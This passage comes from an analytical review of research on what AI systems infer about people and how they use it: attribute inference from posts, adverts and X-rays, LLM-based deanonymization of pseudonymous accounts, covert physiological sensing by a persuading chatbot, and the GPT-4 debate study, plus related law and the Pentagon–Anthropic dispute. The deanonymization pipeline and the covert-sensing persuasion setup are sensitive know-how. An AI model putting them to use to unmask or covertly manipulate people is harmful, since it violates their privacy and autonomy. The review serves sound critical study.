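That makes PRISM better evidence than the Reddit study for the claim that AI infers more, but its design favours the models in several ways. Language models planted the clues, and another language model may associate the same kinds of posts with a 45-year-old accountant, while a real accountant might post something quite different. For two of the models tested, Qwen and GPT-4o, the judging panel included either the same model or a related one. Each model tested also ran in three specialised steps, one that read the text, one that examined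 the pictures and one that combined their findings with the original material. An unaided person has no equivalent, so the human score partly reflects a difference in tools.

The runs compare models with and without images but don't compare people the same way, so they can't show whether models learn more from the pictures than people do. That seems doubtful for sex and appearance, since most people can see both at a glance.

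### Reading personal facts from adverts

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) studied the adverts that Facebook showed to people, which, unlike posts, the users had neither written nor chosen. The adverts a person sees carry personal information because Facebook's software shows each one to the users it predicts will respond. Earlier audits had found that men and women, for example, see different adverts even when the advertiser hasn't asked for this. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped advertisers from targeting people by sensitive categories such as political belief, but its software could still learn who clicks on what.

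The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who donated records of the adverts they saw, about 435,000 in total, or 490 each. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap general-purpose model with no special training for the task, guessed six attributes of each volunteer, including age, education, employment status and party preference. It consistently beat guesses based on census figures. Chen and colleagues found that it matched or exceeded human annotators, at 1/223 of their cost and in 1/52 of the time. A single browsing session, averaging about seven adverts, was often enough for a useful guess.

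The model and the people may not have worked from quite the same material. The model first wrote a description of every advert and then guessed from those descriptions, whereas a person can look at the pictures. The model could have lost some details this way, but it also gained an orderly file on each user, which helps considerably with 490 adverts.

If the model was about as accurate as people, its advantage here is mostly that it saves labour. A person who needed an hour to study each volunteer's adverts would take more than 22 working weeks to get through all 891 volunteers, while a model 52 times as fast would finish in about 17 hours. An advertiser or a government could always have paid for the 22 weeks, but learning how a few hundred strangers vote would rarely have been worth the price. It might be worth a 223rd of that price. The same guesses can also help to link an anonymous account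 to a name.

### Can people tell what they are giving away?

People who could foresee such inferences might at least avoid the posts that make them possible. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 Americans could foresee them in *Beyond PII*. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely it was that somebody could infer each of eight attributes from them. Only one attribute per text was the right answer. Half of the score was for spotting it and half for ruling out the other seven, so a participant who answered "likely" to everything or "unlikely" to everything would score 0.5. Participants did only a little better than chance.

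Wang and colleagues then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a language model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT did better at this task, and Rescriber, a research tool for removing personal details, did worse. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective method, presumably because rewording usually leaves the clue in place. The Melbourne commuter would gain nothing by writing "that odd right turn from the left lane", but replacing the detail with "traffic" would work. Participants who made their texts vaguer or more ambiguous in this way succeeded more often.

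The participants in this experiment didn't have to guess any attributes, so it doesn't show that people are worse at inference than models. A reader may not foresee that a text reveals the author's age, yet still guess the age correctly when asked. The texts were also synthetic, and participants saw only texts from which models can reliably infer something. Still, the result weakens a natural defence of the current situation, that people know what they reveal and accept it.

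### Signals people cannot perceive

Models can find clues in some medical images that people can't, whereas a person reading posts or adverts can in principle find every clue that a model finds. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks to predict the race that patients had reported to the hospital. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC, the ranking measure from the recidivism experiments, of 0.91 to 0.99. Clinical experts often cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

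Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were inferring race from something else that varies between groups, such as body weight or disease. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and the distribution of diseases and the density of breast tissue each reached 0.61. The networks also kept much of their accuracy on images that the researchers had cropped, blurred or filtered, in some cases so heavily that a person could no longer recognise an X-ray. It remained unclear which features the networks were using.

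This is like the finding about sex in photographs of the eye, but it has a practical consequence that the advert study lacks. If a hospital removes names and race from its X-rays before sharing them, AI can still infer the patients' race from the images, and none of the hospital's radiologists could have noticed that the images reveal it.

People miss other signals only because nobody measures them in an ordinary conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI persuader two of these signals, heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on everyday topics such as education and social media. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied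 during each turn. The headset looked and felt the same in all four, and participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

Before they learned of the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 out of 7 without the signals and 3.75 with them. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points in participants' opinions towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. Participants moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't, and conversations with the signals were slightly shorter.

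The chatbot's replies were about as long with the signals as without them. Participants hardened against its position six times in each condition, so sensing didn't visibly reduce backlash. Sensing also made no reliable difference to how pleasant or excited participants felt, although they reported slightly more negative feelings with it. After the experimenters disclosed the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but there was no clear sign that its effect on opinions had gone. Disclosure always came in the middle of the session, so the drop in the ratings may have had another cause, such as boredom.

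The experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot learned something from people's bodily signals and used it, because Wei and colleagues changed two things at once. In the conversations with sensing, the chatbot received the signals and was also told to infer the participant's state of mind and adapt its tone. The instruction alone might have produced the whole effect by making the chatbot more assertive with everybody.

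In a preliminary test, four judges compared replies that the model had written with and without the signals and with and without the instruction. They recognised an adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the signals and 7.1% when it had neither. So the model needed both to produce replies that looked adapted, but such replies can still be adapted to the wrong emotion. A better control would keep the instruction and give the chatbot another participant's heart rate. If the chatbot persuaded just as well with the wrong person's data, its gain from the information would be zero.

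The estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 24 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the extra shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or from almost nothing to a large effect. No human persuader took part, so the study doesn't show whether AI uses such signals better than people do. A salesperson who could see a customer's pulse in real time might also use it well.

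### Base rates and stereotypes

Even if all of these scores are accurate, they may not show that the models learned anything about individuals. If 90% of the users on a forum for nurses are women, a model that always answers "woman" will be right 90% of the time without reading any posts, but wrong about every man. A careful human reader who tries to identify the men, and sometimes mistakes a woman for one, could easily score lower despite extracting more information from the posts.

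Subtracting the performance achieved without the data answers part of this objection, since anyone can guess that a nurse is a woman without reading the posts. Chen and colleagues compared the model with census-based guesses, and using the adverts did improve on those guesses. The objection applies even less to the statements about liked and disliked acquaintances. Each speaker told two truths and two lies, so it doesn't help to know how honest people usually are or to be prejudiced about who lies. The X-ray study wasn't balanced in this way, but AUC compares members of different groups, so a network that gave everyone the same answer would score 0.5.

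PRISM is more vulnerable to guessing from base rates. Its designers drew the fictional users from population statistics, tied each income to an occupation and chose hobbies to suit the user's age group. A model that knows the same statistics can infer a likely income from a job even if the posts never hint at money. The Reddit figures have a similar weakness, since someone could have guessed "young American man" and been right about many Reddit users without reading a comment. Base rates also make the rewriting results of Wang and colleagues look a little worse than they were. If a correct guess counted as a successful inference, a model that knew nothing about the author would still get their sex right roughly half the time, however the text was rewritten.

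Subtraction doesn't remove stereotypes that the data themselves trigger. If a model concludes that a user is over 60 because she sees adverts for hearing aids, it has used the data, but it has also generalised about a group. Inferring Melbourne from hook turns relies on the same kind of generalisation, as does all inference from clues, whether by people or machines. The two examples differ only in how reliable the generalisation is, so it would be odd to credit a detective for the Melbourne inference and dismiss a model's inference about age.

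A weak generalisation fails mainly for unusual people, such as the 25-year-old who sees hearing-aid adverts because she looks after her grandmother. Average accuracy can hide these errors completely, so researchers should also report how often a system is right about people who don't fit the usual pattern, like the men on the nursing forum. How much the errors matter depends on the use. A fraudster who writes to a million strangers profits from being right on average and loses almost nothing on the exceptions, but an employer or police force that acts on a wrong guess about one person can do serious harm.

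## Can AI identify people from scattered records?

Suppose a woman posts under a false name. In three comments written months apart, she mentions that she is a nurse, cycles to work and plays the oboe. She lives in a city of 5 million. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 cycles to work and one in 10,000 plays the oboe, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all three is 5,000,000 ÷ (100 × 50 × 10,000), or 0.1. She is probably the only one, although no single comment identifies her. Linking her account to her name, or to another of her accounts, is called deanonymization.

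Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans, and that four records of where a phone was and when single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. These methods needed tidy data, such as a table of ratings. For the oboist, there are only years of comments, which an investigator would have to read. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could both read such text and match it to a person.

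### Four stages and two scores

Their method has four stages. In the *extract* stage, a model turns a person's posts into a summary of facts that might identify them, such as a profession, a city or a hobby. In the *search* stage, software compares this summary with those of thousands of candidates and keeps the most similar ones. A model then *reasons* about the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the attacker *calibrates* the results by giving each match a confidence score and discarding those with low scores.

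Precision and recall measure how well a system identifies people. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all the accounts that it identifies correctly. Suppose 100 anonymous accounts each belong to someone in a set of named profiles. If a system names an owner for 50 of the accounts and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% (45 out of 50) and its recall is 45% (45 out of 100). If it names only the 20 owners it is most confident about and gets them all right, its precision rises to 100% and its recall falls to 20%. A recall figure therefore means little without the matching precision.

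### What the experiments found

In one set of experiments, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of people, based on their writing, and tried to identify them. The largest group was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the right answers. Before giving the agent the descriptions, the researchers used a language model to remove each person's name, account handles and personal websites, but left in details such as institutions, interests and the names of colleagues.

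| People to identify | Number | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

The test on the scientists is the most realistic, because they were the only people in the table who hadn't revealed their own identities. The AI company Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about how they use AI and published the transcripts with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. They had no answer key and judged the agent's matches by hand, so the 9 correct identifications are less certain than the 226. Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same interviews.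 Lermen and colleagues identified 27% of the scientists they tried, close to Li's 25%. They describe their result as 50% more matches, which is true of the totals.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Including failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6 for Hacker News users and $4 to $15 for scientists.

An agent that searches the web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed, so the researchers also ran tests with a fixed set of candidates. In the main test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1% of them. Search with language-model summaries found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same test, which is still hundreds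 of times the older method's score. Reasoning helped most when errors had to be rare. At 90% precision, it only doubled the share found, from 26% to 54%.

The two methods had different data, so the rise from 0.1% to 45.1% does not measure how much better language models use the same data. The older method represented each person as yes-or-no answers to 332 questions, such as whether they had worked for a certain company. It could not use any fact those questions left out, just as Meehl's formulas could not account for the broken leg. The models had a written summary that could include anything.

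A test with film fans comes closer to comparing the two methods on the same data. It split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into those from the main film forum and those from five smaller ones, then tried to match each user's two sets. Both methods started from the same list of film titles, estimated ratings and dates, but the models' final check also used the full text of each profile. At 99% precision, recall was 0% for the older method and 2.8% for the models.

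That is a much smaller lead, partly because there was little to match for many users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. At 90% precision, the models found just 3% of those users, compared with 48% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both halves.

### Would it work on real accounts?

Lermen and colleagues say that most of their test profiles were easier to identify than real ones. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page probably don't mind being identified, so their posts may reveal more than those of someone who is hiding, even after a model has removed their names. In other tests, the researchers split one account into two, and the halves resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. The recall figures are therefore probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous.

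They argue that precision should carry over better, since a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary account than about a test account. This is only partly right, because precision also depends on how often the person is among the candidates. Suppose a system correctly matches half of the people who are among the candidates, wrongly matches 1% of them, and wrongly names somebody for 1% of the people who aren't. If everyone is among the candidates, 98% of its matches are correct. If only one person in 100 is, then out of 10,000 people it makes 50 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, 99 of them for people who aren't among the candidates, so its precision is only 33%.

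The researchers examined this problem with the split Reddit accounts and reported that their method still had 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this claim is weak. To reach that precision, the method could make at most about one false match per million accounts without a match, but the researchers had only 5,000 such accounts to test it on. They must have seen no false matches at the chosen confidence level, but the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, every 10,000 accounts would produce about six false matches and 0.09 correct ones, a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be anywhere between 1.5% and 90%.

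The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. For the LinkedIn profiles, the measured results roughly fitted a simple formula:

*recall at 90% precision (in %) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)*

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. Recall was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, and the formula gives 45% for a million and 27% for 100 million. The last two figures are extrapolations that assume every person has an account among the candidates.

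The experiments show that someone who posts a lot of personal detail under a false name can no longer count on the number of other users to hide them. Lermen and colleagues go further and conclude that pseudonymity gives no meaningful protection online, but their own results with film fans suggest that it still protects people who reveal little, at least from this method. The models they used date from late 2025, and more reasoning raised recall in several tests, so newer models may well identify more people.

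### When does a lower cost become a new ability?

The researchers say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals their models use, and that the work now takes fewer resources. Their experiments can't confirm this, because no investigators took part. The experiments compared the models with another algorithm, and the claim that the work would take a person hours is an estimate. An investigator might have identified 300 of the 338 Hacker News users, or only 100. Finding out would require testing trained investigators on the same data.

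The concession is plausible, though, since people have done this kind of work for a long time. In 2013 an American tax investigator helped catch Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market under a pseudonym, by searching for old forum posts that led to Ulbricht's email address. The investigator had a good reason to spend hours on one person, but hardly anyone has a good reason to spend that long on an ordinary forum user.

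Making it cheaper to identify people gives a new ability to those who couldn't afford it before. Suppose an investigator takes three hours and charges $150 per account, while an AI search costs $4. A man who would pay $20 to learn which of his neighbours criticised him online can afford only the AI search. An intelligence service that wants to identify one dissident gains no new ability, because it could already afford the investigator.

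The service still gains a great deal from AI if it wants to identify everybody. Having investigators work through 89,000 accounts would cost about $13 million and take more than 130 years of full-time work. AI would cost $356,000, at $4 per account, and could run the searches at the same time. Even if the service could afford the investigators, it would need a hundred or more trained people, any of whom could refuse the work or tell a journalist about it.

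Checking everybody also changes who becomes a target. An investigator usually starts with a reason to be interested in someone, but a service that can examine every account can look for the reason afterwards, among people nobody had suspected of anything.

Lower costs let a rich organisation run many searches and a poor attacker run one, so "only the cost has changed" is true of a single search but misleading about what either can now do. A cheap search still fails if the posts contain too little information, and its mistakes still hurt people. At 90% precision, one in every ten people named didn't write the posts.

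### Practical obscurity and the mosaic argument

American courts have considered for decades whether the law should protect information that used to be protected only by the effort of finding it. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for its summary of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of the information in such summaries is already public in court and police files, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary. The Court recognised a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the information, because finding the original records would take a diligent search around the country, while the summary put the information in one place.

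Lermen and colleagues think pseudonymous users have now lost this protection. But the 1989 ruling interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what the government must release. It didn't stop the government from compiling such summaries for itself.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, is the main limit on the government's own information-gathering. Courts traditionally asked whether each act was a search. Under the mosaic argument, they should also consider the acts together, because many harmless observations can add up to a search. For example, one car journey shows where somebody went that day, but a month of journeys can reveal their religion, an illness and an affair.

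A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in 2010, after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority relied on the narrower point that the police had physically attached the tracker to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, came closer to the mosaic argument. He observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could have followed a car for four weeks, but they would have needed a large team and so would rarely have done it.

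In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant, with about 100 locations a day. Under earlier rulings, people generally lost Fourth Amendment protection for information they had shared with a company. The Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to apply this rule to the phone records. It held that obtaining seven days of them was a search, which would normally require a warrant. The majority stressed how much the records revealed about a person's life, and how cheap and easy such tracking was compared with older methods. It didn't formally adopt the mosaic argument, but its reasoning is similar.

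The usual objection to the mosaic theory is that it has no clear threshold. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2012 that courts would struggle to decide how much surveillance, and which kinds, to add together. *Carpenter* didn't settle this, since the Court left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would count as a search.

AI makes it harder to set a legal limit by counting days of records, because such a limit assumes that a week of records reveals roughly the same amount whoever analyzes it. If a new model can infer much more from the same week, the government can learn more without collecting more records, and a rule about collection may never apply.

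### Purchased data and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *Carpenter* the government had ordered a company to hand over its records, but agencies can also buy data. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought information such as browsing histories and location data from brokers who repackage it from advertising marketplaces, and that the government increasingly uses AI to analyse what it buys. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told Gizmodo in 2026 that the Defense Department's purchases were technically legal.

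That year the use of AI on such data became part of a public dispute between the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began after the department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

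Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and wrote that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". This is the mosaic argument applied to data that the government already has or could easily buy.

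Hours before Amodei's statement, Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, posted that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, according to DW. In the same post, quoted by Common Dreams, he called permission for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

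Both sides therefore say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans, but they may not mean the same thing by it. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, a contract limited to lawful uses already rules it out, and Anthropic's extra clause adds nothing. But Amodei was objecting to running AI over purchased records, which he believed was still legal, and Parnell's denial doesn't clearly cover that.

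Outside experts disagreed about what the Pentagon intended. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Nojeim suspected the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using them on the data it buys. Neither offered direct evidence of a plan to do so.

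On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that might, for example, spy or commit sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* called the designation legally unsound and promised to challenge it in court. Hegseth had used two laws, so the company brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results.

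On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that nothing in the record gave grounds to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly during military operations.

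On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary of its petition in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

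The lawsuits are about whether the government could punish Anthropic for its refusal, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't change whether the government may use AI to analyse records it has bought about Americans. A clause in Anthropic's contract wouldn't do much to prevent such analysis either, because the company had no technical means of enforcing its terms and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth also told Anthropic at a meeting in February that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had ever raised these concerns.

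## Does personal information help AI persuaders more than human ones?

A persuader who knows that a listener is a retired nurse still has to work out what to say to her. The GPT-4 debate experiment is the closest test of whether AI uses such facts better than people do. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published its full results in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). The experiment included human and AI persuaders, each with and without personal information, which are the four groups needed to compare their gains. But the researchers designed it mainly to test whether GPT-4 could out-argue people, and it is rather small for the harder question of who gained more from the data.

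### How the debates worked

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first filled in a survey, and some opponents later saw six facts from it, such as age and politics. Every five minutes, software matched each waiting person with another participant or GPT-4, and randomly assigned a topic and sides. There were 600 debates. For each type of opponent, human or GPT-4, 150 debates gave the opponent the six facts and 150 did not. The debates covered 30 topics, such as school uniforms, the death penalty and military aid to Ukraine.

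Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's and three to write a conclusion, and rated the proposition again. The researchers measured participants' final agreement with their opponent's side, adjusting for their initial agreement. For example, if a woman assigned to defend school uniforms lowered her support for them from 4 to 3, she had moved one point towards her opponent. In human debates with personal information, only one person saw the other's information, and the researchers counted only the opinion of the person whose information was shared.

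They compared each group with participants who had debated a person with no personal information about them. The results are changes in odds, where the odds are the chance that a participant finishes above a given point on the scale divided by the chance that they don't.

| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
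| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. On the five-point scale, participants shifted 0.36 points further towards GPT-4 with personal information than towards a person without it.

Much of that gap came from participants moving away from human opponents' positions. In the 2024 version of the paper, Salvi and colleagues reported that participants whose human opponent had no personal information about them moved an average of 0.22 points away from that opponent's position. Those who debated GPT-4 with personal information moved an average of 0.14 points towards its position, with a margin of error of about 0.19, so the true shift could be zero. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves of the side they had to defend, because they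 wrote their own arguments before reading anyone else's.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, in cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This figure was calculated from the odds ratio (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644), not by counting wins, and no participant debated both GPT-4 and a human.

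Suppose we pair people who have the same initial opinion. One debates GPT-4, which has their personal information, and the other debates a person who has no such information. If 30% of those who debate a person finish at 4 or above in agreement with their opponent's side, raising the odds by 81.2% makes that 44% for those who debate GPT-4. In 1,000 pairs, only GPT-4's participant would reach 4 in about 306, only the human's participant would in about 169, and both or neither would in the other 525. GPT-4 does better in 64.4% of the 475 pairs that differ, but in only 31% of all pairs.

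Reports of the result soon dropped the condition about ties. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, gave the figure both as "64% of the time" and as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive", and Gizmodo repeated the second version. Researchers have also misread the figure. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that GPT-4 out-persuaded a human in roughly two-thirds of trials, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls 64.4% a success rate.

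Both the 64.4% figure and the 81.2% it comes from compare GPT-4 with personal information to human persuaders without it. They combine GPT-4's raw skill with its gain from the information, so treating either as the effect of personalization is a more serious mistake.

### Who gained more?

The odds ratios in the table are enough to separate the two. For GPT-4, having the data multiplied the odds by 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49. For people, it multiplied them by 0.843. Odds ratios combine by multiplication, so the difference in gains becomes a ratio:

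*ratio of gains = 1.812 ÷ (1.219 × 0.843) ≈ 1.76*

If the data had helped both sides equally, this would be 1. The paper's main text reports no test of whether it differs from 1. The paper originally relied on a different comparison, in which GPT-4 with the data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04), and concluded that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did.

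That comparison contained a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) revise the improvement to 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). They advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization rather than to its general persuasiveness. The correction weakens the evidence only slightly, since a P-value of 0.07 is not much weaker than the original 0.04. But the corrected article still says that GPT-4 used the data more effectively than humans, when even the original result would have shown only that GPT-4 gained something from the data.

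The published intervals allow a rough test of that claim. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.76, is 0.57. On that scale, the intervals' widths imply a standard error of about 0.22 for GPT-4's gain and 0.19 for the human gain. The two estimates should be nearly independent because they come from different participants, and if they are independent, the standard errors combine to 0.29. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.0 to 3.1, with a P-value of about 0.05. The result suggests that GPT-4 gained more, but is just about compatible with no difference.

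An experiment this size was unlikely to show whether personal information helps AI persuaders more than human ones. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in gains only if the true ratio was about 2.3 or more. To have the same chance, researchers would need about twice as many debates if the true ratio is 1.76, and nearly ten times as many if it is 1.3.

About 30% of the difference (on the logarithmic scale) comes from people doing worse with the data than without it, which may well be chance. People can usually ignore six facts that don't help them, although reading them uses up some of the four minutes. If the data really made no difference to people, the ratio falls to 1.49, and the evidence for a difference is no stronger than in the corrected comparison. But if the data really helped GPT-4 and hurt people, the choice of scale can't have created the difference.

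The human group with data is also the weakest part of the design. The researchers' preregistered plan treated it as an optional extra that they might run on some of the topics. The 2024 version had 820 participants across all four groups. The other three groups were complete, but this one had only 110 debates, with 40 still to come. The 80 people who joined later were therefore all in this group, so random assignment can't have balanced them against the others. This probably did little harm, since the estimate only moved from −17.4% to −15.7%.

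### What the design does to the result

The most serious problem with the comparison is that GPT-4's instructions changed along with its data. When GPT-4 had no personal data, the researchers told it only to argue its side concisely. When it had the data, they also told it to use that information to persuade its opponent. In every condition, they told human debaters to be as persuasive as possible. Some of GPT-4's 49% gain may therefore come from the instruction rather than the data. As in the experiment with heart rate and pupil size, a control with another person's data would have separated the two effects.

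The human debaters were ordinary people who earned about $3.15 for finishing a debate, whether or not they changed anyone's mind. This mostly inflates GPT-4's lead in general persuasive skill, since it affects human debaters with and without personal information about their opponents. It probably also inflates how much more GPT-4 gained from that information than people did, because the human debaters had little reason to think hard about an opponent's age and job. A good canvasser, who is used to adapting to strangers, might have gained a lot from the same six facts.

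The time limit is harder on the people who had personal information, because they had to read it, work out what followed from it and write an opening argument in four minutes, with no extra time. The result is therefore too favourable to GPT-4 as a measure of what people are capable of, but it is a reasonably fair guide to live online arguments, where nobody gets extra time either.

GPT-4 also had handicaps. The researchers used a 2023 version and limited it to one or two sentences per stage, while people wrote longer texts. Both probably lowered its raw skill, so we can learn little from the experiment about how far ahead of people a current model would be. They could have either raised or lowered its gain from personal information. A newer model might infer more from the six facts. But a model limited to two sentences has to choose one argument, and knowing the opponent's politics helps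 it choose. With more room, it could make every good argument it has, and the data might add less.

GPT-4 also seemed to do less well where opinions were strong. On the ten "high-strength" topics, the increase in odds for GPT-4 with data was 64.2%, but this was not statistically significant (P = 0.14). This is weak evidence that strong opinions protect people, because the estimate is not much below the overall 81.2%, rests on a third of the debates, and has a confidence interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. In the researchers' originally planned analysis, which excluded the human group with data, the effect was significant in all three groups of topics.

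The topic groups are also odd. The researchers sorted topics by how far the opinions of a separate sample of online workers were from "neutral" on average, which put abortion and the death penalty in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength one. In the 2024 version, Salvi and colleagues found that these groups hardly matched how strongly their own participants felt.

Finally, the researchers measured features of GPT-4's arguments such as pronouns, emotional words, analytical language and reading difficulty, and found no meaningful change when it had the personal data. They suspect that GPT-4 kept its style but raised different issues. That is plausible, since an argument for a basic income based on a student's rent and one based on a pensioner's heating bill could easily get identical scores on all these features. So the finding doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored the data,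 but there is still no direct evidence that it used the data well. One simple test would be to show readers an argument and several profiles and ask which profile it was written for.

Participants' belief that they were debating an AI explains only a small part of GPT-4's effect. They recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent. But adjusting for this belief reduced the effect of GPT-4 with personal data from 81.2% to 70.2%.

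### Later experiments

When the paper came out, Science Media Centre Spain published a comment calling for the study to be extended to other models and to the more usual situation, in which the model gathers the facts about the user itself. Two later experiments gave newer OpenAI models and people the same information about their audience, although neither is a replication of the debates.

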